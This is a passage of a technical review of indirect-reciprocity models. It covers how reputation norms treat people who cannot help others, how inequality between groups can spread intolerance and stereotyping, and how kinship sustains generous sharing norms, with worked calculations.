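Fishman's *Indirect reciprocity among imperfect individuals* (2003) covers the temporary case, in which individuals are sometimes willing but unable to help, which he called involuntary defection. People in good condition lose little by helping, while people in need gain a great deal. A farmer with a full barn hardly misses a sack of grain that could get a neighbour through a failed harvest. If their fortunes can reverse, both are better off with an arrangement in which whoever has grain gives it to whoever has none.

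This is mutual insurance, in which c is the premium and b the payout. The table uses the earlier example, with b = 5, c = 1 and half the population strong at any time, but adds people who are strong half the time and weak otherwise. As before, nobody blames the weak for failing to give.

| Payoff per round | Always strong | Always weak | Strong half of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive norm | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
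| Exclusive norm | 2 | 0 | 1 |

People who are always strong gain 0.5 by excluding the weak. People who alternate between being strong and weak lose 1, because they avoid having to help the weak while they are strong but get no help when they are weak themselves. With these numbers, the strong would have no reason to adopt an exclusive norm together if they expected to be weak more than a sixth of the time, as long as later rounds count as much as present ones. If helping reduced the helper's payoff by only 0.01, expecting to be weak about 0.2% of the time would be enough.

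Fishman (2006), in *Involuntary defection and the evolutionary origins of empathy*, argued that reciprocity even depends on such changes of fortune. Except in special circumstances, someone who can always give a certain kind of help when asked doesn't need that kind of help himself, so it is unclear why he should take part (his r/d in the earlier condition is zero). People who can help now have a reason to do so because at other times they can't, and may need help themselves.

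The insurance argument fails for a person who will never be able to give. The others can stop helping him without losing any of their own cover, because none of it would have come from him. If they can't end up in his position, as when the condition is present from birth, they also have no reason to preserve such help for their own future use. An inclusive norm still gives each donor a reason to help him, but the strong as a group gain by excluding him.

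If anyone can become permanently unable to help, everyone has reason beforehand to want cover for those who do, just as people buy disability insurance. Once an accident has disabled someone, the others could gain by abandoning him. They have reason not to if they still face the same risk and abandoning him would undermine their own cover. In the models of Lotem and colleagues and of Roberts, inability lasts a lifetime but isn't inherited, so it is equally likely under every strategy. Image scoring nevertheless gives those who can't help no special protection.

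Reputation can also undermine insurance for people who temporarily cannot help others. Illness often makes people need help while preventing them from giving it. Under simple standing, a sick person who fails to help a recipient in good standing gets a bad reputation, and others may refuse to help them for the rest of the illness, when help is worth most. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) cites work showing that where environmental risk is high, resource sharing depends strongly on past reputation and functions as social insurance. A good reputation provides little such insurance if one failure to help during a crisis erases it.

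### How the leading norms treat people who make more mistakes

Le and Baek (2025), in *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness*, asked how the leading eight norms treat people with different error rates. Most of their analysis concerns mistakes in judging others rather than failures to help. Each of 100 people has a fixed chance, between zero and a half, of assigning the wrong reputation, and each keeps a private opinion of everyone else.

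Le and Baek found the clearest penalty for error-prone people under Judging, or L8, a strict norm that supports very little cooperation when opinions are private. They argue that this penalty makes L8 the best protected of the leading eight norms against assessment errors. Error-prone people do worse because they give more help, while receiving almost as much as others. By Le and Baek's approximation, someone who never misjudges regards practically everybody as bad under L8 and so gives almost nothing, while someone who judges at random regards half of the others as good and helps them. Under simple standing, someone who never misjudges regards about 75% of others as good, compared with the random judge's 50%, so carelessness reduces giving.

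A norm can therefore punish deviation severely in a population where few people help each other. The L8 norm protects the payoffs of careful observers, but because it is so strict, people who need help get little from it.

Le and Baek's additional calculations on behavioural errors, in which a person who means to help refuses or one who means to refuse helps, come closer to inability. Under six of the eight norms, people who made such errors more often received lower payoffs. The exceptions were L8 and stern judging, under which a person's conduct hardly affects his reputation, because everyone eventually regards everyone as bad under L8 and private opinions again become random under stern judging. The comparison with inability isn't exact, since people who can't help never help by mistake, but it suggests that norms under which conduct still affects reputation penalise people for failures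 they didn't intend.

### What it would take to excuse inability

None of the leading eight norms can excuse someone for being unable to help, because under them a donor's new reputation depends only on his current reputation, the recipient's reputation and the act. A rule that excused inability would also need information about whether the donor could have helped. It could then leave his reputation unchanged when he could not. Someone who can never help would keep the good standing he started with, and an inclusive norm would protect him.

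Observers would have to know the donor's condition at the time of the encounter, which is often harder to find out than what he did. When the inability is short-lived, cooperation can survive without this knowledge. Fishman's 2006 analysis of direct reciprocity found that cooperation is evolutionarily stable only if players show a simple form of empathy, in that they don't retaliate when a partner punishes them for an involuntary defection. Suppose that Ann fails to help Ben because she is ill, and he refuses to help her the next time. Their cooperation resumes if she accepts his refusal and helps him when she can, but it may never recover if she refuses him in return. Ben doesn't need to know that she was ill, but Ann loses the benefit of his help that time, and the approach doesn't work for people who can never resume helping.

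If observers accept excuses, people who could help have a reason to feign inability. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) models this problem. People first decide whether to contribute to a public good. Contributing normally costs γ, but with probability p a person faces hardship that raises the cost above what the contribution is worth to others. Observers see who contributes but can't reliably tell who faces hardship. If someone withholds a contribution without facing hardship, observers mistake them for a hardship case with probability ε.

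Strangers then decide whether to trust each person. Trusting someone costs the stranger c and gives that person b. The trusted person can then give the stranger b at a cost of c, or give nothing back. People differ in patience, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much they value the next round's payoff relative to this round's. Those whose patience is at least c/b reciprocate, because the next stranger's trust is worth at least c to them.

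Lie-Panis and colleagues compare two norms. Under the flexible norm, strangers trust contributors and people who appear to have faced hardship. Under the rigid norm, they trust only contributors. A person without hardship contributes under the rigid norm if his patience is at least γ/b, but under the flexible norm it must be at least

γ / [(1 − ε) × b],

because a false excuse sometimes works. With γ = 0.5, b = 2 and ε = 0.4, the thresholds are 0.25 and about 0.42. People whose patience lies between them contribute only if nobody accepts excuses.

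The flexible norm survives as long as enough people with an apparent excuse will reciprocate. If c = 1 and b = 2, at least half of them must. As an invented but consistent example, suppose that one person in five faces hardship and that 70% of people reciprocate. If ε is 0.25 and 15% are impatient enough to withhold without hardship, about 61% of those with an apparent excuse are trustworthy. If ε rises to 0.45 and the impatient share to 25%, the figure drops to 48%. Trusting people with excuses then leads to a loss on average, even though most of those excuses are genuine.

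The rigid norm can sustain cooperation in some cases where the flexible one fails. But under the rigid norm, very patient people contribute even in hardship, when contributing harms them more than it helps others. Lie-Panis and colleagues predict flexible norms among family and friends and for hardships that are easy to verify, and rigid norms among strangers. They point out that women in late pregnancy often get seats on public transport, while those in early pregnancy, whose needs are comparable but less visible, rarely do. The example fits the theory, but the paper doesn't test the theory with new data.

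In this model, hardship makes contributing harder but not impossible, and it doesn't affect a person's ability to reciprocate later. Strangers accept the excuse because of that ability. They would gain nothing by trusting someone who could never return the benefit, even if his excuse were genuine. The flexible norm therefore covers temporary inability, but the reasoning behind it doesn't extend to permanent inability.

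Under indirect reciprocity, the return doesn't have to come from the recipient, so observers could in principle excuse permanent inability as well. It may even be the easier kind to verify. A bad back on moving day is hard to disprove, whereas someone who feigns a lifelong disability has to keep up the act in front of everybody. Where both kinds are equally hard to check, feigning reduces the expected loss from refusing, because a false excuse sometimes protects the refuser. The condition for helping in an inclusive population becomes

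w × q × (r/d) × s × b × (1 − ε) > c.

With b = 5, c = 1, s = 0.5 and the other factors at 1, a strong person does better by feigning inability than by helping if the excuse works more than 60% of the time. If c is only 0.01, the excuse has to work more than 99.6% of the time. But each strong person who starts to feign inability reduces the share of people who give help, which lowers s for everyone else. Once half of the strong are feigning, s has dropped to 0.25, and with c = 1, feigning is better than helping if the excuse works more than 20% of the time.

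## Two groups with unequal resources

In the models with phenotypic defectors, the people who cannot help are chosen at random and look like everyone else. But poverty is often concentrated in groups that people can recognise by religion, language or skin colour. Members of a poor group then more often fail to help than members of a rich one. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta (2014), in *Spreading of intolerance under economic stress*, divided a population into two recognisable groups and asked when members of one would start to shun the other. Martinez-Vaquero (2023), in *Inequality leads to the evolution of intolerance in reputation-based populations*, then made one of the groups poorer.

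### Wealth as a failure rate

Both models use the donation game in a very large population, where a share y of the people belong to group A and the rest to group B. People meet at random, within and across groups, and follow one of the leading eight norms. An attempt to help sometimes fails because the donor lacks the means. When it fails, the donor loses nothing and the recipient gains nothing, so observers can't tell the attempt from a refusal.

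In the 2014 model, everyone has the same failure rate. In the 2023 model, the rate is eA in group A and eB in group B, and Martinez-Vaquero calls these rates economic stress. The average over the whole population is

e = y × eA + (1 − y) × eB.

In the model, wealth affects only how reliably donors are able to help. Rich and poor donors give the same benefit b at the same cost c, so the model doesn't cover cases where the rich give more or where giving is a greater hardship for the poor.

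Martinez-Vaquero measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, a standard index that is zero when all incomes are equal. With two income levels, it is the richer group's share of all income minus its share of the population. If income is proportional to the rate of successful help, this gives

G = y × (1 − y) × (eB − eA) / (1 − e).

G is positive when A is richer and negative when B is. If A makes up 70% of the population and never fails, while B always fails, then A has all of the income and G is 0.3. Changing G while e stays the same shifts wealth from one group to the other without changing the total.

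Tolerant people ignore group membership. Intolerant people follow the usual norm within their own group, but never help anyone from the other group and regard everyone in it as bad. They also consider members of their own group good for refusing to help an outsider and bad for helping one.

### How failure turns into a bad reputation

Reputations come to depend on wealth even if everyone is tolerant. Neither paper includes the calculation below, but it follows from the verdicts and actions that both list for the leading eight.

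The papers sort the eight norms into groups I, II and III. The 2023 paper focuses on one representative norm from each of groups I and II, called strategy I and strategy II here. The calculation depends on how the norms treat an encounter between two people who both have bad reputations.

| A bad donor meets a bad recipient | Strategy I | Strategy II | Group III |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the norm prescribes | help | refuse | refuse |
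| New reputation after helping | good | bad | bad |
| New reputation after refusing | bad | good | bad |

Strategies I and II also assign different reputations to a good donor who helps a bad recipient, but nobody does this when everyone is tolerant.

Suppose that everyone is tolerant and A never fails, so that all members of A are in good standing. Under strategy II, a member of B gets a bad reputation only by failing a recipient in good standing. If g is the share of the whole population in good standing, this happens with probability eB × g, which leaves a share of 1 − eB × g of group B in good standing. Since g is itself y plus (1 − y) times that share, the solution is

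(1 − eB × y) / (1 + eB × (1 − y)).

Under strategy I, people in bad standing can recover only by successfully helping someone. If h is the share of B in good standing, the numbers who lose and regain it balance when

h × eB × g = (1 − h) × (1 − eB).

At eB = 1 the right side is zero, so h must be zero. Under group III, only help to a recipient in good standing restores a reputation. The right side then also contains g, which cancels, so h = 1 − eB. The table shows the results for y = 0.7.

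| Failure rate of B | B in good standing, strategy II | Strategy I | Group III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 76% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 54% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 30% | 25% |
| 1 | 23% | 0% | 0% |

Members of A help recipients in good standing and refuse the rest, so these are also the rates at which A helps B. When half of B's attempts to help fail, A refuses more than two in five of the members of B who need help, even though no one in A is biased against B and both groups follow the same norm.

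The norms differ little until B is very poor. At eB = 1, no member of B ever helps anyone, but under strategy II, 23% of them are in good standing because they have just refused someone in bad standing. Under strategy I and group III, such a refusal doesn't restore good standing.

Under strategy II, a smaller poor group also does worse. With eB = 0.5, 63% of B would be in good standing if B made up 70% of the population, and 57% if it made up 30%. At eB = 1, the figures are 41% and 23%. When most people have good reputations, a poor person more often meets someone whom it is considered bad not to help.

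### Whom the rich and the poor try to help

Martinez-Vaquero reports how often members of each group intend to help members of their own group and the other, before any failures. Under strategy II, inequality in a tolerant population doesn't change how often people intend to help overall, but it shifts that help toward the rich. By the calculation above, the overall rate is 1/(1 + e), or 77% at a global failure rate of 0.3. If the groups are equally poor, people intend to help members of each in 77% of encounters. If A, the richer group, makes up 70% of the population and G rises to 0.3, people intend to help recipients from A in 100% of encounters and those from B in 23%.

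The poor may even favour rich people who discriminate against them. In one of Martinez-Vaquero's examples, the rich group A has become intolerant, the poor group B is still tolerant, and everyone follows strategy II. With y = 0.7, G = 0.3 and e = 0.3, members of B intend to help members of A about three times as often as they intend to help each other.

The reason follows from the list of verdicts. In this example, members of A, the rich group, help each other in 70% of their turns as donors, and tolerant observers in B usually give them credit for it. In the other turns they refuse someone from B. A refusal damages the donor's reputation only if the recipient was in good standing, and few members of B are, so most refusals do no damage. As a result, members of B regard 91% of A as good but only 28% of their own group, a ratio of about 3.3.

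The example is the most extreme possible with these values of y and e. By the paper's formulas, eA = 0 and eB = 1, so B's members never succeed in helping anyone, rich or poor. The finding therefore describes whom the poor think worthy of help, rather than a flow of resources from poor to rich. With less extreme inequality, some attempts to help would succeed.

Under strategy I, the same members of B would intend to help everyone they meet, because they all have bad reputations and that norm prescribes help between two people with bad reputations. Martinez-Vaquero interprets this as a sympathetic attitude that prevents bad reputations from spreading among people who lack the means to help, but weakens punishment for those who deserve it. In the calculation, however, members of B never give the help they intend at eB = 1, and even a tolerant A refuses everyone in B. Under strategy II, a tolerant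 A would help members of B in about 16% of their turns as recipients.

### When intolerance can spread

To find out whether intolerance can take hold, Martinez-Vaquero puts a few newcomers with the opposite attitude into one of the groups and checks, once reputations have settled, whether they earn more than the group's other members. Martinez-Vaquero runs this test for each of the four combinations of attitudes in the two groups. All published results use a benefit of twice the cost, since the 2014 paper had shown that a lower benefit-to-cost ratio favours intolerance in general.

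| Group that receives newcomers | Other group | Newcomers | Result under strategies I and II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant | Tolerant | Intolerant | Can succeed, most easily in a poor minority |
| Intolerant | Tolerant | Tolerant | Can succeed, often only after wealth has shifted towards an intolerant minority |
| Tolerant | Intolerant | Intolerant | Succeeds almost always, especially if the intolerant group is the majority |
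| Intolerant | Intolerant | Tolerant | Never succeeds |

Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta had found that when everyone has the same failure rate, a minority can become intolerant if failures are common enough or b is low enough relative to c. The 2023 paper adds that populations that resist intolerance when wealth is equal can become open to it when wealth is unequal. It concludes that inequality can promote intolerance even more than general poverty does.

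In the 2014 model, intolerance spreads when a society is so poor that e exceeds (b − c)/b. People who never help anyone can also spread under this condition. If b is twice c, more than half of all attempts to help must fail for intolerance to spread.

A similar calculation is possible for two unequal groups under strategy II. A donor pays c only if his attempt succeeds, and helping a recipient in good standing improves his reputation only if it succeeds, so his own failure rate drops out of the comparison. A good reputation makes others try to help him, and on average they succeed at a rate of 1 − e. Refusing a recipient in good standing can therefore pay only if

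(1 − e) × b < c.

This is the condition for inclusive norms with 1 − e replacing s, the share of people who can help. At b = 2c, it requires e to be above 0.5, however unequal the groups are. If this is right, inequality under strategy II can matter only in a society where most help already fails. Martinez-Vaquero's remark that intolerance can prosper when global conditions are "not too harsh" suggests a milder requirement.

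The tests establish only whether the newcomers' attitude begins to spread, not whether it takes over the group or coexists with the old one. In some cases, intolerance can begin to spread in a tolerant group, and tolerance can begin to spread in the same group once it has turned intolerant, which suggests a lasting mixture. Martinez-Vaquero finds this only in minorities that are richer than the rest of the population.

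The effects of intolerance once it has entered one group are clearer. Intolerant newcomers at first help their own group less than its tolerant members do, because they punish those who help outsiders. Once everyone in the group is intolerant, this reason for punishment disappears, and they help each other more than the tolerant members they replaced did. Meanwhile, tolerant people in the other group help them less. A poor majority that stays tolerant therefore withdraws much of its support from an intolerant rich minority by applying the same norm as before.

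Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, found a related advantage for the larger group in another two-group model. If the majority refuses to help, the minority can't sustain cooperation even among its own members, but the majority can still cooperate if the minority refuses. Donors in the model can treat insiders and outsiders differently, and a norm can contain separate rules for judging behavior within and between groups, such as stern judging within a group and simple standing between groups. With four situations to judge in each case, there are 256 possible norms, some of which led to fair cooperation and others to unfair cooperation.

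They also simulated individuals who learned by trial and error which actions paid off. These learners reached fair cooperation under fewer norms than the stability analysis had allowed. When the benefit of helping was low, they reached it only if some of them were cooperative at the start. So a norm may fail to produce fair cooperation even if it would sustain it once established.

Smit and Santos also relax one restriction in Martinez-Vaquero's model, because their payoff formula allows a different benefit and cost for each group. The benefit depends on who receives the help, not on who gives it, so the formula can describe a poor group for whom help is worth more, but not a rich group that can give more than others.

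### Norms that resist intolerance

Intolerance never enters a fully tolerant population that follows one of the two norms in group III. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta attribute this to the strictness of these norms, under which a person in bad standing can recover only by successfully helping someone in good standing. A donor who refuses outsiders in good standing will therefore find it hard to regain good standing. Even when both groups are intolerant, tolerance can sometimes return to the minority. Under the other six norms, this is impossible unless someone subsidises help. Intolerance can still spread into a tolerant minority if the majority is intolerant, but under far fewer conditions.

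They conclude that societies with stricter ethics resist intolerance better than those that are lenient towards people who don't help. But the same strictness is bad for the poor and can leave them without help. In the earlier table, the norms in group III leave fewer members of B in good standing than the other norms do at every failure rate between 0 and 1. When B can never help, A refuses to help any of B's members, even if nobody in the population is intolerant.

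Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta chose not to let observers know why someone failed to help, because learning people's motives would take much more complex reasoning than watching what they do. Knowing someone's group makes the reason somewhat easier to guess, since observers who know that B's members often lack the means to help could judge their failures more leniently. None of the tolerant strategies does this, because tolerance in these models means ignoring group membership altogether.

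### Redistribution and subsidies

In the 2023 model, redistribution affects reputations by lowering the poor group's failure rate and raising the rich group's, while the average stays the same. Suppose the rich group, A, never fails, the poor group, B, always fails, and A makes up 70% of a tolerant population that follows strategy II. If redistribution gives both groups a failure rate of 0.3, the share of B in good standing rises from 23% to 77% because its members help more reliably, while A's share falls from 100% to 77%.

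Martinez-Vaquero looks for combinations of eA and eB at which intolerance can't enter either group. If such a combination is possible with the population's current total wealth, redistribution can prevent intolerance, but only if it makes wealth more equal overall. Giving more to the group in which intolerance threatens to appear can protect that group, but if this widens the gap in the other direction, intolerance may appear in the group that has become poorer.

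The effect of redistribution also depends on when it happens. In some populations, it still works after the smaller group has become intolerant, but it takes two steps. Wealth first has to shift in that group's favour until tolerant newcomers can spread in it, and then towards a distribution that is safe for both groups. In other populations, redistribution can only prevent intolerance. Once one group has become intolerant, the other will probably follow, and after that no distribution of wealth brings tolerance back. Martinez-Vaquero regards these results as the best case, since redistribution in the model costs nothing.

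The 2014 paper examined another policy, in which an outside body pays some of the cost of helping people from the other group. The calculations assume that it pays the full cost, which is the most effective case. If only one group receives the subsidy, that group can become tolerant under some conditions, but the other remains intolerant. If both receive it, even a fully intolerant population can return to tolerance. But the subsidy doesn't make anyone better able to help, so intolerance can spread again when the payments end unless economic conditions have improved by then.

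### Judging people by their group

Intolerant individuals in these models call every outsider bad, whatever the outsider has done. Stereotyping is less extreme, because people judge outsiders by the past conduct of the outsiders' group. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues, 2024) models this with two groups of equal size and wealth. An observer forms a stereotype by assessing one random member of a group and applying the verdict to every member. Donors rely on the stereotype in a fraction p of their decisions. In the rest, they use the recipient's own reputation, and looking it up reduces the donor's payoff by a small amount η.

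If everybody discriminates between good and bad recipients, stereotypes don't necessarily harm cooperation. They can even increase it when people share their views of groups more widely than their views of individuals, because people then disagree less often about reputations. But stereotypes also weaken the reason to help, because a person whose group's reputation depends on a random member has little to gain from helping.

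Kawakatsu and colleagues tested this with b = 3, c = 1 and error rates of 2%, in a population where everyone shared the same information. When donors relied on individual reputations, cooperation was stable against people who never help. When donors used stereotypes in two thirds of their decisions, the only stable outcome was that nobody helped. If looking up individual reputations lowers donors' payoffs enough, people who always stereotype can displace those who never do, and people who never help can then displace the stereotypers.

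Stereotyping can also be hard to reverse. In one example, people who already stereotyped heavily continued to do so as η fell, even at values where a population without stereotypes would have been stable. The rate of stereotyping fell abruptly from about 85% to zero only when η dropped below about 0.35.

Frequent failures to help are among the conditions that encourage stereotyping in this model. Poverty is one cause of such failures in Martinez-Vaquero's model, so the two problems could reinforce each other, although neither paper combines them. For example, in the tolerant population with y = 0.7 and eB = 0.5, 43% of B is in bad standing under strategy II. An observer who judged each group by a single member would condemn all of B 43% of the time and would never condemn A. That judgment would cover even B's most reliable helpers, so members of B who managed to help despite their poverty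 would gain almost nothing by doing so.

*Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* reaches a more favourable conclusion about a different kind of stereotype. In its model, rare newcomers sometimes ignore a recipient's own reputation and rely on the average reputation of people who follow the population's usual strategy. With b = 1.5, c = 1 and error rates of 2%, the number of stable cooperative combinations of norm and strategy rises from 25 without such stereotypes to 60, including all of the original 25, when newcomers always use them. Since only the newcomers stereotype, this doesn't show that a population would benefit if everyone did.

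Eight of the additional combinations cooperate almost as much as the leading eight. They use the same assessment rules as the leading eight and differ only in whether a bad donor helps a bad recipient, which is also how the actions of strategies I and II differ. When errors are rare, this choice hardly matters because two people in bad standing almost never meet. In a society with a very poor group, such meetings can be common. At y = 0.7 and eB = 1 under strategy I, they make up 30% of encounters in which a member of B is the donor. The paper's formulas for how much stereotyping the new combinations need assume small error rates, so they may not hold in such a society.

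The paper also warns that stereotypes based on categories people cannot control can do harm. In its model, a strategy's average reputation reflects how its followers choose to act, apart from occasional errors. A poor group's average reputation also reflects how much its members can give, so a donor who relies on it will refuse people for being poor as well as for being unwilling to help.

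## Unequal ability and the norms for sharing

In the two-group models, wealth only affects how often an attempt to help succeeds. *Socially Enforced Nepotism* (Jones, 2016) lets people differ by degree in how much they can help others and how much they sacrifice to do so. Jones wanted to explain generalized reciprocity, anthropologists' term for sharing, typically among kin, in which nobody expects an exact return. In his model, strong individuals help people who can return nothing because other strong individuals reward them for it. But the model also has a stable norm under which the helpless get almost nothing, so Jones needed a further argument, based on kinship, to explain why the generous norm would prevail.

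### What help costs the strong and the weak

Donors in the donation game only decide whether to help. In Jones's model they also decide how much. A donor of ability a who accepts a cost c produces a benefit of

b = a^(1 − t) × c^t,

where t is a number between 0 and 1. If t = 1/2, b is the square root of a × c, so a gift of b costs the donor b²/a. A benefit of 1 then costs 1 at ability 1, but only 0.01 at ability 100.

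Because t is less than 1, large gifts cost disproportionately more than small ones. At t = 1/2, doubling a gift quadruples its cost. Someone with an ability of 100 can give 0.5 at a cost of 0.0025, or 5 at a cost of 0.25. For someone with an ability of 1, a gift of 0.5 costs 0.25 and a gift of 5 costs 25, which is five times what the recipient gains. If the two insist on equal exchange, the weaker one will want both gifts to be 0.5, which maximizes her net gain. The stronger one could give ten times as much at an extra cost of about 0.25, but matching that gift would leave the weaker one worse off than if they exchanged nothing.

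### Reputation as an estimate of ability

Jones defines a distributional norm as a rule for how much a donor of a given ability should give to a recipient of a given ability. People know their own ability but not anyone else's. They see what others give and to whom, and infer how able each donor must be if he is following the norm. This estimate is the donor's reputation, and it determines how much others will give him. Since the gift the norm prescribes also depends on the recipient's ability, a donor's reputation depends on the reputations of the people he has helped. Jones compares this to ranking web pages, where each page's score depends on the scores of the pages that link to it.

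A reputation is therefore a number, rather than good or bad as in the earlier models. A strong person can pass for a weaker one by giving less, but then receives only what weaker people receive under the norm. For a norm to be stable, everyone who takes part must receive more than they lose by giving, and must do better by showing their true ability than by posing as weaker or stronger.

Jones adds a third condition because donors could also be inconsistent, for instance by treating the strong generously and ignoring the weak, a pattern that no single ability would explain. His onlookers then assign an intermediate reputation, but they count gifts that are too small more heavily than gifts that are too large. An inconsistent donor therefore gets a lower reputation than a consistent one who has sacrificed as much in total. This protects weak recipients, because a donor who neglects them can't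 easily make up for it by being lavish with the strong.

### Three norms in one small group

A small example with invented numbers shows how these conditions limit generosity. Suppose that t = 1/2 and that people are strong (ability 4), medium (ability 1) or helpless (ability 0). In each round, everyone is a donor once and a recipient once with a person of each kind. For simplicity, reputations can only be 4, 1 or 0.

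| Norm | Strong donor gives to strong, medium, helpless | Medium donor gives to strong, medium, helpless | Net gain of strong | Net gain of medium | Net gain of helpless | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure altruism | 2, 2, 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −0.50 | 1.75 | 2.50 | 3.75 |
| Balanced | 2, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.44 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.94 |
| Generous | 2, 0.75, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.30 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2.55 |

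Under pure altruism, donors give whatever adds most to the total, whoever the recipient is. This norm produces the highest total of the three, but it is unenforceable. A strong person loses 0.50 per round by following it and would gain 2.50 by posing as helpless, so the strong would stop giving. Jones likewise finds that no stable norm can match the payoffs of pure altruism.

Under the balanced norm, two people always give each other the same amount, set by the weaker one's preference. Nobody gains by posing as someone else, but people who cannot give any help receive none.

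The generous norm is a simple case of generalized reciprocity. A strong person who follows it earns 1.30. If he posed as medium, he would give up only 0.13 instead of 1.20 by helping others, but other strong people would give him 0.75 instead of 2, and he would earn only 1.13. Medium people earn 0.75, more than the 0.50 they would get by posing as helpless. The norm is therefore stable, even though a strong donor gives up 0.06, a small amount, to help a helpless person who will never give anything back.

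The advantage of being known as strong comes entirely from other strong people, because medium donors give 0.5 to both strong and medium recipients. If each person met only medium and helpless people, a strong person would earn 0.30 by following the generous norm and 0.44 by posing as medium. The norm would fail because nobody could reward a strong person well enough. The same applies to someone much stronger than everyone else.

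Generosity also has an upper limit, because strong people have no reason to show how much they can do unless they remain sufficiently better off than weak ones. For example, if the strong gave 1 to medium people and 0.75 to the helpless, they would earn 1.11 by following the norm and 1.38 by posing as medium. Jones finds that, among the norms that respect this limit, the one with the highest total net benefit includes substantial help for people with no ability.

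Jones assumes that donors get to help randomly selected people, so the strong are recipients as often as the weak. Jones also assumes that a given benefit is worth the same to everybody. The result therefore doesn't extend to strong people who rarely need anything.

### Why stability leaves the question open

Exactly balanced reciprocity is stable if everyone already has an accurate reputation, but if the estimates start out wrong, they never converge on people's true abilities, and many become wildly exaggerated. Jones compares this to tit-for-tat, a strategy in which each player copies the other's last move, so two players who use it can't get back to cooperation after a mistake. His remedy, which he calls almost balanced reciprocity, is to let the weaker person receive slightly more than she gives.

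With this change, people can learn one another's abilities from scratch. In one simulation, 40 players started with random private guesses. Each helped five others per round, and every onlooker saw three of those five acts, made a new guess and averaged it with the old one. The guesses converged on the true abilities, and generalized reciprocity gave similar results. This is encouraging because private opinions under stern judging became random in the other simulations, although Jones's onlookers missed some acts but didn't misread any they saw.

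Almost balanced reciprocity and generalized reciprocity both meet all the conditions for stability, so a strong person loses by giving the weak more than the norm requires under the first, or less than it requires under the second. As with inclusive and exclusive norms, incentives keep either norm in place once people share it but don't determine which one they come to share.

### What selects between the norms

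To find out which norm would spread, Jones mixed "balanced" players, who follow almost balanced reciprocity, with "generous" players, who follow generalized reciprocity. Each kind judges everyone by its own norm, so every player has two reputations, one among each kind. In a group of 40, half of each kind, one balanced player had an ability of 1.925 but a reputation of only 1.156 among generous players, who expect such an able person to help the weak more. One generous player had an ability of 1.725 but a reputation of 1.958 among balanced players, who mistook his extra help for extra ability.

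This mistake benefits generous players, but usually not enough to make up for being in the minority, so the more common kind of player usually earns more within a group. Both kinds usually earn more in groups with many generous players, which favours generosity when groups compete. But as long as everyone sticks to their own norm, competition within groups has a stronger effect, and whichever norm is more common at the start takes over.

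The outcome changes when players compromise. Jones first let each group settle on a norm between the two, at the point that best fits what its members would otherwise have given. Both kinds of player then do better than they would by holding out. But the strong influence the compromise more than the weak do, which usually gives balanced players a slight advantage. Where most of the strong are balanced players, the compromise favours the strong and therefore balanced players. Where most of the strong are generous, it favours the average member, who may be of either kind.

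Relatedness can reverse this small advantage. Let R be the degree of relatedness within a group, n the group's size and p the share of balanced players in the whole population. The number of balanced players in a typical balanced player's group, including that player, is

1 + (n − 1) × (R + p − R × p),

and in a typical generous player's group it is

(n − 1) × (p − R × p).

Jones used groups of 40 with R = 0.06, which is about the relatedness between a person and a first cousin's child. If 90% of the population are balanced players, a typical generous player is in a group with about 7 generous members, compared with 3.7 for a typical balanced player. With R = 0, the numbers would be 4.9 and 3.9, and they would differ only because the generous player is counted in his own group.

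Three extra generous members can't win a contest in which the majority does best, but they can move a compromise towards generosity, which raises their group's average payoff. In Jones's simulations at this level of relatedness, rare generous players did better than common balanced ones when there was compromise and worse when there wasn't.

He found a similar effect when only some players compromised. In this version, a third kind of player adopts whatever compromise fits the group, while the other two kinds never compromise. The adaptable players generally do better than either of the others. Once they are common, a few generous relatives can be enough to shift the group's norm toward their own. The population then changes from a mix of adaptable and balanced players to a mix of adaptable and generous players, and doesn't change back.

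Jones reports what usually happened in simulations with randomly drawn abilities, not what must happen. The simulations also assume that groups with more offspring contribute proportionately more to the next generation. The argument depends on this assumption, though it is milder than assuming that whole groups die out and others replace them.

### What remains without kinship

None of the stability conditions includes relatedness, so unrelated people who care only about their own payoffs can sustain generalized reciprocity if they already follow it and enough of them are strong. But without relatedness, nothing in the model explains why the generous norm would replace the balanced one. If players refuse to compromise, the more common norm still prevails. If they compromise, nothing offsets the slight advantage of balanced players, so generosity would probably decline even from a high starting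 point.

Jones told Siegel, a science writer at the University of Utah, that kinship still matters in his theory and that "it doesn't work with just a random group of individuals." He added that the mathematics doesn't work for groups as large as nations. Feelings that evolved in small societies might still affect how people treat those they think of as distant kin, but he called this speculative.

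In the formulas for group membership, R only measures how strongly players of the same kind cluster together, and people who share a norm may also cluster because they seek each other out. If people also copied members of successful groups more often, a generous norm might spread among unrelated people in much the same way. This is a conjecture, since Jones didn't model it.

The relatedness needed depends on the size of the group, n. Jones's rule of thumb is that R should be much larger than 1/n. The other members then carry more copies of a player's genes, in total, than the player does, so a norm that benefits the average member is best for those genes even if it is worse for the player. In a group of 40 with R = 0.06, the others carry about 2.3 copies for each one of the player's own, a comfortable but not huge margin.

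The assumption is realistic for at least some small societies. Jones (2025), in *Extraordinary siblings*, cites a sample of 24 groups of Amazonian horticulturalists with a median size of 43 adults. Average relatedness within groups ranged from 0.016 to 0.216, with a median of 0.079. He also describes the Culina of western Amazonia, who regard all members of their local group as siblings and expect them to share food and possessions. Those who repeatedly fail to share risk accusations of witchcraft, so a reputation for meanness can have serious consequences there, even among distant relatives.

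The 2025 paper also has a simpler model of why relatives would enforce help to someone who can't repay it. Two brothers, Ivan and Alyosha, can help a third, Dmitri, who can never return it. By Hamilton's rule, a brother acting alone should help if the cost is less than half the benefit, because the relatedness between brothers is 0.5. But each also benefits genetically when the other helps Dmitri, so they can do better by agreeing to help together, in proportion to their abilities. If Ivan's ability is A and Alyosha's is B, with A at least as large as B, the agreement is worthwhile as long as c/b is below

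½ × (A + B) / (A + ½ × B).

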